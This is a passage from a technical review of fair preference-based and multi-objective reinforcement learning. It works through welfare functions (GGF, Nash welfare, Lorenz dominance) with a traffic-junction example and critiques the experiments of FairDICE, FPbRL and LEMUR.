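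The remaining difficulty is that actions can tie under the linear weights. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with one action that gives two users (1, 4) and another that gives them (3, 1). The goal is to maximise the product of the users' expected returns. The best policy takes the (1, 4) action 58% of the time, which gives average returns of 1.83 and 2.75 and a product of 5.04. The corresponding linear weights are the reciprocals of those returns, about 0.545 and 0.364, and under them both actions score exactly 2. An algorithm that maximises the weighted sum could therefore take the same action every time and still reach the highest score, although the product would be only 4 or 3.

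FairDICE, which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, breaks such ties by adding a penalty for departing from that behaviour. If the penalty is strictly convex, only one policy is optimal, and Kim and colleagues prove that the weighted-sum problem and the welfare problem then have the same solution. The algorithm learns the weights while it maximises welfare, so nobody has to search for them.

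The proof covers welfare functions that apply a strictly concave function, such as a logarithm, to each user's return and add up the results. The GGF is not one of these, because it weights each user's return according to its rank.

Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE in a grid world with three goals, using 300 recorded runs of random behaviour. A policy trained to maximise the total return mostly went to the nearest goal and scored 0.50 on an index where 1 means perfectly even returns. The fair policy scored 0.996 and kept 95% of the total return. However, *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, found that the published code differed significantly from the algorithm in the paper. It also found that the method behaved unpredictably, which undermines the idea of using it without tuning its settings. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the proof.

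Suitable linear weights can help find a fair policy, but they can't make a reward model reproduce a judge's fair choices, because at best they give $xy$ the same score as $xx$ and $yy$.

### Fair on average or fair every time

When a policy makes random choices, the welfare of the average returns can differ from the average welfare of the runs. Suppose each run at the junction ends as either (9, 1) or (1, 9), with equal probability. The average returns are (5, 5), which have a welfare of 7.5. But each run has a welfare of 5.5, so the average welfare is also 5.5.

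| Policy | Welfare of average returns | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A or its mirror image, equally often | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Always B | 6 | 6 |

The mixed policy is better than B by one measure and worse by the other. For any concave welfare function, average welfare is never higher than the welfare of the averages.

Some researchers maximise the welfare of average returns, and others maximise average welfare. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer's policy gradient method maximises the welfare of average returns, while their GGF-DQN maximises average welfare as an approximation. Kim and colleagues also use the welfare of average returns. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise average welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run.

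Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that average welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment, so they aim to maximise the welfare of average returns. However, they derive step rewards from running totals, and these rewards add up to the welfare of a single run. An agent that maximises the average of this sum therefore maximises average welfare. The two goals coincide if every run of a policy gives the same returns, but not in general.

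Which measure is better depends on whether the same people are affected again and again. Commuters who cross the junction every day can make up for a bad morning with a good one, so their average returns matter most. A patient who receives one course of treatment gains nothing when another patient does well. The length of a run also matters. If one run includes both a (9, 1) turn and a (1, 9) turn, its totals are (10, 10), and the two measures agree.

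Maximising average welfare can require memory. In an example by Fan and colleagues, one of $n$ users receives 1 point at random, and the agent then gives 1 point to everyone except a user of its choice. An agent that remembers who received the first point can leave that user out, so everyone ends with 1 point. An agent that sees only the current state has to guess, and usually leaves someone with nothing. If welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, average welfare is 1 with memory and $1/n$ without it, which is 0.1 for ten users.

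Average welfare is also harder to maximise than the welfare of average returns, for which the best policy can be computed efficiently when the environment is small and fully known. Fan and colleagues prove that when welfare is the geometric mean, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for average welfare in every case, under standard assumptions about computation. This is because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods fairly, which is already hard.

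### Nash welfare and Lorenz dominance

The geometric mean is known as Nash welfare:

$$\mathrm{NW}(v) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Nash welfare gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 4, so it ranks B first, as the GGF does. Its main advantage is that the units of each user's reward do not affect the ranking. Suppose we count people instead of cars, and each car on road 1 carries two people while each car on road 2 carries one. The segments become (18, 1) and (8, 4). Nash welfare still ranks B first, but the GGF now ranks A first, with a score of 10 to B's 8.

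Fan and colleagues saw the same advantage in a task where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum began to collect swords and ignore gems, while an agent trained on Nash welfare kept roughly the same balance.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this property to argue against the GGF. They propose four axioms for a fairness measure: it should respect Pareto dominance, ignore the users' identities, vary continuously between policies, and compare two policies only by the ratio between each user's returns under them. They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, apart from measures that always give the same ranking.

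The GGF fails the fourth axiom because counting people instead of cars reverses its ranking of A and B. With either count, road 1 gets 2.25 times as much under A as under B, and road 2 gets a quarter as much. The max-min rule fails this axiom too, as well as the one on Pareto dominance.

The objection relies on the fourth axiom. If the units are arbitrary, as when each user reports satisfaction on a private scale, a measure that depends on them is hard to defend. But the axiom also rules out asking who is worst off, since that requires comparing users' levels. When the returns are minutes of waiting or numbers of people, such comparisons make sense, and a designer has good reason to use them.

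Nash welfare also has practical drawbacks. It is zero whenever anyone gets nothing, however well the others do, and it doesn't work with negative returns such as minus the waiting time. Mandal and Gan also show that the welfare an algorithm loses while it learns can grow exponentially with the number of users, which does not happen with the GGF or max-min. Part of this growth occurs because they measure welfare as the product of the returns without taking the root, and the product itself can grow exponentially.

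Lorenz dominance compares outcomes without relying on a single formula. It sorts each outcome's returns from the worst-off user upwards and compares the running totals. One outcome dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

| Outcome | Sorted returns | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 1, 9 | 1, 10 |
| Segment B | 4, 4 | 4, 8 |
| Even mixture of A and its mirror image | 5, 5 | 5, 10 |

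The mixture's average returns dominate both segments, but neither segment dominates the other. When Lorenz dominance ranks two options, every GGF with decreasing weights ranks them the same way. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the weights. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis uses Lorenz dominance to learn a set of policies, from which someone still has to choose one. An adjustable version allows for different views of fairness. The method found fair policies for transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam, and outperformed common alternatives, particularly with many objectives.

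Nash welfare also depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to every return, A becomes (19, 11) and B becomes (14, 14). The products are 209 and 196, so Nash welfare now ranks A first, while the GGF still ranks B first by 21 to 20.5. This matters if the rewards come from comparisons, which often leave the zero point undetermined. The GGF has a similar problem if the zero point shifts by different amounts for different users. For example, adding 10 to road 2's returns alone would make road 1 look worse off in both segments.

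## Learning rewards from welfare-based preferences

To train a policy on the GGF, an algorithm needs to know how much each user gains at every step. PbRL exists because people often can't write down such rewards, even for one user. *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) combines the GGF with PbRL. Its method, fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning (FPbRL), learns a separate reward for each user or objective from comparisons that already take fairness into account.

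FPbRL deals with fairness among the parties a policy affects. Like the 2017 system, it treats all answers as coming from a single teacher.

### Three changes to the 2017 method

| | 2017 method | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's output for one step | One number | $K$ numbers, one per objective |
| Score of a segment | Sum of the numbers | GGF of the $K$ sums |
| Goal of the policy | Highest expected return | Highest GGF of the expected returns |

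Let $\hat{\mathbf r}(s,a)$ be the vector of $K$ estimated rewards for one step. FPbRL adds up these vectors over a segment of $k$ steps to get an estimated return vector,

$$\hat{\mathbf R}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat{\mathbf r}(s_t, a_t),$$

and puts its GGF into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \mathrm{GGF}_w\big(\hat{\mathbf R}(\sigma^1)\big)}{\exp \mathrm{GGF}_w\big(\hat{\mathbf R}(\sigma^1)\big) + \exp \mathrm{GGF}_w\big(\hat{\mathbf R}(\sigma^2)\big)}.$$

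The cross-entropy loss stays the same.

At the junction, with one point per car and weights of 1 and ½, segment A (9 and 1) scores 5.5 and segment B (4 and 4) scores 6. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is therefore $1/(1+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.38$, compared with 0.88 under the 2017 formula. This figure depends on the scale of the weights. If we scale them to add up to 1, it becomes 0.42, but B still scores higher.

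The new formula can represent a judge's preference for B over both A and its mirror image, because each of those lopsided segments scores 5.5. When the score was a plain sum, no positive values for the cars on each road could produce this ranking.

Each answer also has a different effect on training. If the teacher picks B, the update raises B's score and lowers A's. Road 2 is worse off in A and has twice the weight, so the update changes its estimated return in A twice as much as road 1's. The reward model's current estimates determine which road counts as worse off, and they may be wrong early in training.

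FPbRL trains the policy with PPO, using the GGF gradient from Siddique and colleagues' 2020 work but replacing the known rewards with learned ones. The 2023 paper describes maximising the GGF as a convex optimisation problem because the GGF is concave. The problem is convex in the average returns achievable by policies that can choose actions at random, but not in the weights of a neural network, so training can still end at a poor policy.

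The 2017 system also lacked the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, because it did not discount rewards within a clip. Discounting can make turn-taking look uneven. Suppose that in a 50-step clip, road 1 has the green light for the first half and road 2 for the second, and cars pass at the same rate throughout. With a discount factor of 0.99, road 2's return is only 78% of road 1's.

### Otters, gold and traffic lights

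Siddique and colleagues tested FPbRL on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Objectives | The agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Population densities of sea otters and abalone | Introduce otters, control their numbers, prevent poaching, do half of each of the last two, or do nothing |
| Resource gathering | Gold, gems and stones | Move up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 grid |
| Traffic lights | Waiting times on the four sides of a junction | Four changes of the lights |

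They compared FPbRL with a standard PbRL method and ordinary PPO, both of which are trained to maximize total reward. The GGF weights halved from each objective to the next, starting with the worst-off, so the worst-off side of the junction had 53% of the total weight. After training, they ran each agent 100 times, averaged the returns and calculated the GGF of the averages. They also measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, as in the 2020 study, and recorded the lowest and highest objectives. The results are averages over at least five training runs.

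In the conservation task, otters and abalone are both endangered. Introducing otters carelessly can wipe out the abalone, but neglecting the other measures can also drive one of the species to extinction. The simulation includes population growth, poaching and oil spills. Of the three methods, FPbRL had the highest GGF score and the most even population densities across the two species.

In the resource task, the grid always contains two stones, one piece of gold and one gem. When the agent collects an item, a replacement appears at a random location elsewhere. Gold and gems are worth 1 and stones are worth 0.4. PPO and standard PbRL collected some resources at the expense of others, while FPbRL had the most even results, and its lowest objective was higher than theirs. These results measure value, so an even result can still mean uneven numbers of items, since five stones are worth only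 as much as two pieces of gold. Leaving the stones behind wrongs no one, so the task tests balancing objectives more than fairness to people.

The traffic task simulated a standard eight-lane junction in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. FPbRL again had the highest GGF score. It also had the most even waiting times across the four sides of the junction and reduced the longest of them, though its total waiting time was slightly higher than that of the other methods. Siddique and colleagues explain that FPbRL gave priority to lanes with fewer cars, while PPO and standard PbRL favoured crowded lanes. They argue that FPbRL's approach prevents any single vehicle from waiting much longer than the rest. That is plausible, but they measured waiting times by side of the junction, not by vehicle.

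They also argue that the loss from fairness is not excessive, and cite the other two tasks as support. That loss is hard to quantify because the paper presents its results in graphs without tables.

As in the 2020 study, evenness is better evidence than the GGF score, and FPbRL had the lowest coefficient of variation in all three tasks. The experiments support the claim that FPbRL can find more even policies than a method that maximises a total. They don't show how much worse it performs because it has to learn the rewards. To measure that, Siddique and colleagues would have needed to include GGF-PPO with the true rewards, which the 2020 study had already tested on similar conservation and traffic tasks. The paper also doesn't report how many comparisons the teacher answered, so we can't judge how practical the method would be with people.

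### Where the fairness comes from

A program supplied all the preferences in these experiments. Siddique and colleagues say the key difference between FPbRL and the 2017 method is that the welfare function determines preferences, instead of the segment's reward. This suggests that FPbRL's scripted teacher preferred the segment with the higher GGF value, while the teacher for standard PbRL preferred the one with the higher total reward. But Siddique and colleagues don't state the rule for either teacher.

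If that reading is right, the two methods differed in their labels, reward models and policy goals. No experiment changed one of these at a time, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the labels.

Some algebra helps here. Suppose that FPbRL received labels from a teacher who only counts cars. To fit them, its reward model must give A a score of 10 and B a score of 8. It can do this by assigning both roads the same return, about 6.67 each in A and 5.33 each in B:

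$$6.67 + \tfrac12\cdot 6.67 \approx 10, \qquad 5.33 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5.33 \approx 8.$$

The reward model would fit the labels perfectly but represent a 9–1 split as even. A policy trained on these rewards would let through as many cars as possible, whichever road they were on.

Other reward vectors fit the same labels, but they lead to the same policy. Sorting the returns matters only if some steps favour one component and other steps favour the other. A clip that combined both kinds of step would then score too high to match the total. If the clips combine the steps in enough ways, an exact fit therefore rules out such a mix of steps, and the GGF behaves like a plain sum.

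| Teacher judges by | Reward model | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total | One number | The total |
| Total | Vector and GGF | The total |
| GGF | One number | Part of the preference for evenness |
| GGF | Vector and GGF | The GGF |

The 2023 experiments seem to have compared only the setups in the first and last rows. With enough data, the setup in the second row should do no better than the one in the first, so a vector reward model and a fair policy goal produce fairness only if the teacher's answers already reflect it.

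How much the vector adds once the labels are fair depends on the third row. In the resource task, it may have added little. The state includes a running count of each resource, so even a single-number reward could learn to favour whichever resource the agent had collected least. In the traffic task, the state contains waiting times and the density of cars, which could also let a single-number reward favour a neglected side. Running standard PbRL on FPbRL's labels would help test this.

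### Which reward belongs to which road

Now suppose that the teacher does judge by the GGF. With two objectives and weights of 1 and ½, the GGF is equal to

$$\mathrm{GGF}(R_1,R_2) = 0.75\,(R_1 + R_2) - 0.25\,|R_1 - R_2|.$$

For A, this gives 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. The formula uses only the sum of the returns and the size of the difference between them, so swapping the two components of the reward model doesn't change any prediction. We therefore cannot tell from the labels which component belongs to which road. That assignment may depend on the network's random starting values.

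If the same swap applies everywhere, it doesn't harm the policy, because the order of the components doesn't affect the policy's goal either. Knox and colleagues require only that the learned reward lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true one, so the swap would not count as a failure by their standard. But a city that wanted to check how road 2 was doing, or to prioritise the road with the hospital, would need other evidence about which component belongs to which road.

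A swap that applies only some of the time is much worse. Suppose that no clip contains both morning and evening traffic. The reward model could then match the components to the roads one way in the morning and the other way in the evening, and still fit every label. Here is what would happen if the controller chose A both times:

| | True returns (road 1, road 2) | Learned returns |
|---|---|---|
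| Morning | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| Evening | 9, 1 | 1, 9 |
| Whole day | 18, 2 | 10, 10 |
| GGF for the day | 11 | 15 |

Choosing B both times gives each road 8 cars and a GGF of 12. The learned rewards would therefore favour a controller that neglects road 2 all day. A neural network often treats similar situations alike, which makes this mistake less likely, but the labels would not correct it. Clips that linked morning and evening would help, but a clip of a second or two can't do that. A simpler precaution might be to give each component only one road's traffic data, if the designer knows in advance which measurements belong to which road.

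Swapping also causes problems for ensembles like the one in the 2017 system. If one FPbRL network outputs (9, 1) for A and another outputs (1, 9), both give the correct welfare, but their average is (5, 5). An ensemble would have to match up the components before averaging them.

For the same reason, the loss cannot be convex. If it were, the average of two best fits would also be a best fit. But averaging a reward model with its swapped copy makes every clip look even, and such a model cannot fit a teacher who cares about evenness. Training may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best. For comparisons that allow an "incomparable" answer, Drago and colleagues similarly prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

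### What the labels do determine

Unlike ordinary labels, welfare-based labels can reveal how the two roads' returns compare. The GGF's weights change at the point where the returns are equal, so a teacher's answers on either side of that point help locate it. In principle, this solves the problem of separate zero points for each road.

It works only if the teacher sees some clips where road 1 is worse off and some where road 2 is. If road 2 is worse off in every clip, the GGF is $R_2 + \tfrac12 R_1$, and A scores 5.5 whether its returns are (9, 1), (7, 2) or (11, 0). *LEMUR* notes more generally that under fixed weights, a label constrains only one combination of the rewards. In FPbRL, labels constrain a second combination only if the other road is worse off in some clips.

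The labels also do not reveal whether the designer has chosen the same weights as the teacher. Suppose that the teacher uses 1 and ½, but the designer assumes 1 and ¼. The reward model can still reproduce the teacher's scores by learning different returns:

| | True returns | Learned returns | Score with weights of 1 and ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 9, 1 | 8.67, 3.33 | 5.5 |
| Segment B | 4, 4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 6 |

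The policy then applies the designer's weights to the learned returns, and the two errors cancel. With two objectives and an exact fit, the trained policy therefore follows the teacher's weights, whatever weights the designer picked. This is useful because a person who judges clips is unlikely to know their own weights. But the learned returns misstate what each road receives, so an audit based on them would make A look more even than it is.

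The cancellation does not always work with three or more objectives, because the weights then differ in more than one way and changing the rewards cannot always compensate for those differences.

More objectives can also make the rewards harder to identify. In the model of Drago and colleagues, the only ambiguity with two objectives is which is which, but with three or more, infinitely many transformations of the rewards fit the same answers. Their model measures conflict by the standard deviation of the differences in utility, which stays the same under many rotations. FPbRL allows fewer transformations. With three objectives and weights that are each half the previous one, the only linear changes that preserve every GGF score are reorderings of the components.

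With equally spaced weights, even more reward models fit the same labels. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the returns (1, 1, 4) and (3, 3, 0) both score 9, although the third party is far ahead in the first and far behind in the second. In general, replacing each return with twice the average minus that return leaves the GGF unchanged under equally spaced weights. A reward model that ranked the best-off party as worst-off and vice versa would therefore fit the labels equally well.

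### Fair clips and fair policies

When FPbRL fits the labels, it uses the GGF to calculate the welfare of each clip. When it trains the policy, it applies the GGF to the expected returns, which average over many possible runs. A policy's expected returns can therefore have high welfare even if each of its clips looks unfair.

For example, a controller that chooses A and its mirror image equally often has average returns with a higher GGF than B's. But a teacher who judges each clip by the GGF will prefer B to either segment 62% of the time.

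This can still lead to the right policy. If the teacher judges only what each clip contains, the reward model can learn that the returns are (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), and the policy stage can then find the best policy, which mixes the first two. But if someone checks the finished controller by showing its clips to the same teacher, those clips will lose most comparisons with B.

The disagreement comes partly from the length of the clips. If each clip showed two turns of the lights, the teacher could compare (10, 10) with (8, 8). These have GGF scores of 15 and 12, so the teacher would pick the alternating controller 95% of the time.

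It also reflects the choice between the welfare of average returns, which is FPbRL's policy goal, and average welfare, which Fan and colleagues maximise. If each clip were a complete run, ranking the clips by average welfare would put B first, as the teacher does.

A more serious problem arises if the teacher remembers what happened before the clip. Suppose the teacher adds the previous turn's cars to those in the clip, then judges the totals by the GGF:

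| Previous turn | Totals if A follows | Totals if B follows | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 10, 10 (GGF 15) | 5, 13 (GGF 11.5) | 97% |
| 9, 1 | 18, 2 (GGF 11) | 13, 5 (GGF 11.5) | 38% |

If each history is equally common, the teacher chooses A 67% of the time. A reward model given only the clip can fit these choices only by scoring A above B. It would then rate a controller that always chooses A above one that always chooses B, although this teacher would object as soon as the first controller chose A twice in a row. Adding the running totals to the state would supply the missing information, but only if someone could measure what each road had received.

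Asking the teacher to judge decisions instead of outcomes would not remove the difficulty. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* that whether an individual action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy. For example, giving road 1 a long green light is a good decision only if road 2 will get the next one. Cousins and colleagues add that methods based on counting mistakes or measuring regret therefore do not carry over easily. A teacher who sees one clip usually doesn't know enough about the policy to say whether the decisions in that clip were fair.

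### Flawed teachers and other ideas of fairness

In the journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) test FPbRL with less reliable synthetic teachers, whose flaws include short-sightedness, deviations from the intended preferences and perturbed feedback. They report that FPbRL still learned policies that were both efficient and impartial.

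These flaws can affect judgments of fairness in different ways. If a teacher that judges by the GGF reverses 10% of its answers at random, its chance of preferring A to B rises only from 38% to 40%, so the two segments look closer in value but B still ranks higher.

Short-sightedness can change how a teacher ranks clips. Suppose a short-sighted teacher of the kind used in B-Pref discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step. It judges a 50-step clip in which road 1 has the green light for the first half and road 2 for the second. The same number of cars get through on each road, but the teacher gives the second half 93% of the weight, so this even clip looks more lopsided than segment A. Such a teacher would favour lights that switch very quickly, because only then would both roads get a green light in the heavily weighted part of the clip. At a real junction, frequent switching wastes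 time, so both roads could end up worse off.

All these teachers apply the right welfare function badly, but a person might use a different one. They might care about the longest individual wait, about whether the drivers on one road are going to a hospital, or only about the total. Others might think a 9–1 split is fair if nine times as many cars are waiting on road 1. Under the GGF, this view would count as a bias towards road 1, because the GGF depends on how many cars get through on each road and not on how many were waiting.

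Siddique and colleagues said in 2023 that they used synthetic preferences because these were easy to obtain and suitable for testing. They said FPbRL could readily be used with people, and left human feedback and other welfare functions for future work. Using human feedback is practical because the software needs only a choice between two clips, whoever makes it. But the fairness of the result depends on people's choices roughly following the GGF, which an experiment with synthetic teachers can't test.

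A mixed panel would also be a problem. Suppose half the judges at the junction count cars and half judge by the GGF. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins 63% of all comparisons. FPbRL fits a single reward model to the pooled answers and puts A ahead of B by about 0.53, even though half the panel wants a fairer split. The judges who count cars have more influence because they see a 2-point gap between the segments, while the others see a gap of only half a point and answer less consistently.

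## Learning separate rewards for conflicting objectives

FPbRL needs a welfare function before training starts and fits one reward model to everyone's answers. A designer can postpone choosing the welfare function by learning several rewards separately and training several policies, each with a different balance between the rewards. *LEMUR*, a 2026 method by Adikari, Peng and colleagues, learns one reward model per teacher. It reuses the reward model from an earlier method that asked the teacher to answer under stated weights on the objectives. Drago and colleagues instead look for several objectives within one teacher's judgment, and let the teacher decline to rank two segments.

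### Answers under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show the teacher two segments along with a list of weights $w$, one for each objective. The weights add up to 1, and the teacher picks the segment that is better under them. The reward model outputs a vector $\hat{\mathbf r}$ for each step, and the predicted probability is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \mid w) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t\, w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t\, w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t\, w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

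Suppose road 1 at the junction has a weight of 0.7 and road 2 has 0.3. Segment A (9 and 1) then scores 6.6 and segment B (4 and 4) scores 4. If we swap the weights, A scores 3.4 and B is preferred. The preference switches at a road 1 weight of 0.375. We can therefore use answers under many different weights to learn what each road receives and which component belongs to which road, information that FPbRL's labels don't contain. The policy also takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change the balance later without retraining.

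Mu and colleagues prove that if the Pareto frontier (the set of all Pareto-optimal policies) is convex, a perfect teacher can find all of it by comparing long enough segments under every set of weights. If the frontier is not convex, the teacher compares policies on one objective at a time, which is enough to check Pareto dominance. The first proof does not cover ties. With all the weight on road 1, outcomes of (9, 1) and (9, 4) are equally good, so the procedure keeps (9, 1) even though (9, 4) dominates it. Using only positive weights avoids this.

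In each feedback session, a scripted teacher judged 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. A person working at the pace of the 2017 contractors would need two and a half to four hours to give that many. The resulting agents achieved about the same average utility as agents trained on the true rewards in three benchmark tasks, and did better in an energy-storage task and a highway-driving task. They probably did better because of a training problem in the agents trained on the true rewards, whose performance on the highway task fell sharply early on and recovered slowly.

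It is less clear that people could answer such questions. Drago and colleagues object that the expert has to assign a number to each objective and then combine the numbers. To compare A and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a judge would more or less have to count the cars and multiply, and someone who can do that could probably write down the reward.

### One reward model per teacher

In *LEMUR*, each scripted teacher $j$ has a fixed profile of weights $\omega_j$ over the environment's hidden rewards $\mathbf r$, which gives the teacher a utility of

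$$u_j(s,a) = \omega_j^\top \mathbf r(s,a).$$

Training then follows these steps:

1. The agent explores for 50,000 to 100,000 time steps, seeking unfamiliar states as in PEBBLE.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step segments from this exploration, and a separate reward model learns from that teacher's answers alone.
3. The system relabels all stored experience, as PEBBLE does, but with one reward per teacher.
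4. Six policies train with soft actor-critic, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. They share their experience, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to spread the policies out.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training ends.

The teachers' answers also depend on weights that vary from query to query, so that the labels constrain more than one combination of the hidden rewards. The system draws these weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that add up to 1:

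$$\omega^{(n)} \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(30\,\omega_j).$$

For a profile of (0.6, 0.4), the first weight is usually drawn between about 0.5 and 0.7. The scripted teacher uses the drawn weights to answer comparisons, and the reward model is also given them.

This has the same drawback as Mu and colleagues' method, because people don't know their weights, but it is optional. When Adikari and colleagues gave each teacher three ordinary single-output reward networks, the system still learned good compromises in a running task, though its results were somewhat lower and more variable.

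LEMUR's choice to take every clip the teachers see from the first stage seems riskier, because later sessions add answers but never show what the current policies are doing. Ibarz and colleagues found that judges could correct an exploit once it became common in the clips, but LEMUR's teachers would never see an exploit that emerged after the first stage. This did no obvious harm in the simulated tasks.

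The profiles also limit which teachers LEMUR can represent. Each scripted teacher uses a weighted sum, so LEMUR can represent two residents who each favour their own road, but not one who wants an even split.

### Two teachers and four tasks

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR with two scripted teachers on four tasks:

| Task | Hidden rewards | Teacher A's weights | Teacher B's weights | Queries per teacher in each session |
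|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Progress, landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 | 200 |
| Hopper | Speed, jump height, energy | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 500 |
| Cheetah | Speed, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 300 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | Progress, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 300 |

On Cheetah this came to 3,900 queries per teacher. More queries improved the results, but 260 per teacher were enough to train adequate policies. LEMUR came closer than any other method to an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities. It also stayed close to that agent with three or four teachers, and when the two Cheetah teachers' weights were as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1.

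Two baselines combined the teachers' feedback. The pooled baseline trained one reward model on all the answers. The averaged baseline trained a reward model for each teacher, then trained one policy on the mean of the models' rewards. Both made almost no progress, which Adikari and colleagues take as evidence that combining conflicting feedback into one number degrades performance.

That explanation seems unlikely for the averaged baseline. The mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, and LEMUR's six policies start with evenly spaced weights, so some of them train on nearly the same reward. A more likely cause is that the baseline trains only one policy, which has no others to share experience with. On Cheetah, turning off shared experience reduced LEMUR's performance more than removing relabelling or the exploration stage did.

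The pooled baseline is also a weak test of disagreement. A scripted teacher's answer depends only on the two segments and the weights drawn for that query, so both teachers would give the same answer under the same weights. The pooled reward model uses those weights too, so it has no contradictory labels to average. Real residents who disagree about the junction would not supply weights that explain their answers.

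The teachers on Cheetah agree more than their profiles suggest. One policy earned 2,332 points by teacher A's utility and 1,485 by teacher B's. Solving the two utility equations gives 4,025 points for speed and −208 for effort, so most of each teacher's score came from speed.

This affects the welfare scores as well. The best compromise that LEMUR found on Cheetah had a GGF of 4,886, compared with 3,313 for the method of Mu and colleagues. But since the effort reward is a penalty, teacher A's utility is higher than teacher B's whenever the robot moves forward:

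$$u_A - u_B = 0.2\,(r_{\text{speed}} - r_{\text{effort}}) > 0.$$

Teacher B is therefore always the worse off. With GGF weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the welfare score becomes

$$\tfrac23 u_B + \tfrac13 u_A \approx 0.47\, r_{\text{speed}} + 0.53\, r_{\text{effort}}.$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum, and the weights never swap. The higher score shows that LEMUR found a better combination of speed and effort, but it gives very little information about fairness between the teachers.

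### The comparison with FPbRL

Adikari and colleagues also report that FPbRL made no progress on three of the tasks. On the fourth, it got reasonable returns but did not close the drawer. They attribute this to its fixed welfare function, which leads to one policy instead of a set.

Their own experiments point to other causes. On the three continuous-control tasks, they trained FPbRL with PPO, as in the original work, but trained LEMUR with soft actor-critic. When they switched LEMUR to PPO on Cheetah, it learned far more slowly, and so did an agent trained with PPO on the true rewards. We should therefore expect FPbRL to start slowly on that task, however good its rewards are. They replaced PPO with soft actor-critic in another baseline because they thought PPO would put it at an unfair disadvantage. The optimiser can't explain everything, though, because FPbRL also failed at the spacecraft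 task, where it used a version of soft actor-critic.

The GGF itself does not seem to be the problem. When Adikari and colleagues had all six of LEMUR's policies maximise a GGF of the learned rewards on Cheetah, the results were about as good as with weighted sums.

They also had to adapt FPbRL, which was designed for one teacher who judges by the GGF. Their version uses the two teachers' utilities as the objectives. They say that FPbRL learned from GGF-based preferences, but they also say that it received exactly the same feedback as LEMUR, whose teachers judge by weighted sums. If the second description is right, FPbRL was fitting the GGF to preferences that were not based on it.

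The scoring favours methods that return several policies. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues record the best recent return from any policy in the set, so the two teachers' scores can come from different policies. Suppose one teacher at the junction counts only road 1's cars, the other counts only road 2's, and the controller can choose A, its mirror image or B at each turn. A policy that gives more weight to the first teacher always chooses A, and one that gives more weight to the second always chooses the mirror image. A set of six such policies would score 9 cars per turn for each teacher, although each policy neglects one road. A single controller that alternated between A and its mirror image would score only 5 for each.

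Another of their measures, hypervolume, has a similar bias. It is the size of the region between a poor reference point and the outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. With (0, 0) as the reference point, a policy that averages (5, 5) has a hypervolume of 25. Adding policies at (9, 1) and (1, 9) raises it to 33, though the first policy is no better. The comparison between LEMUR and the method of Mu and colleagues is fairer because both return six policies on most tasks. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on Hopper and about the same on the other three tasks.

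FPbRL would have fit naturally in the GGF comparison, which covers only LEMUR and the method of Mu and colleagues. This adaptation of FPbRL learned poorly within the allotted training time, but that isn't enough to conclude that learning separate rewards works better than putting a welfare function into the preference model.

### A small study with human teachers

The researchers then acted as the teachers on Cheetah. Teacher A was to prefer fast running, and teacher B was to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of side-by-side videos over eight sessions, which took less than 30 minutes in all.

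A policy trained only on teacher A's answers ran with long, bounding strides. One trained only on teacher B's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues describe a LEMUR policy as balanced between the two, but they judged this by looking at the movement. They acknowledge that because the teachers knew the method, the experiment can show that it is feasible, but not how well other people would do as teachers.

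The teachers could mark two clips as equally good or skip a pair they found incomparable. Skipping a pair loses the information that two goals conflict in it, which Drago and colleagues want to keep.

### "Cannot compare" as an answer

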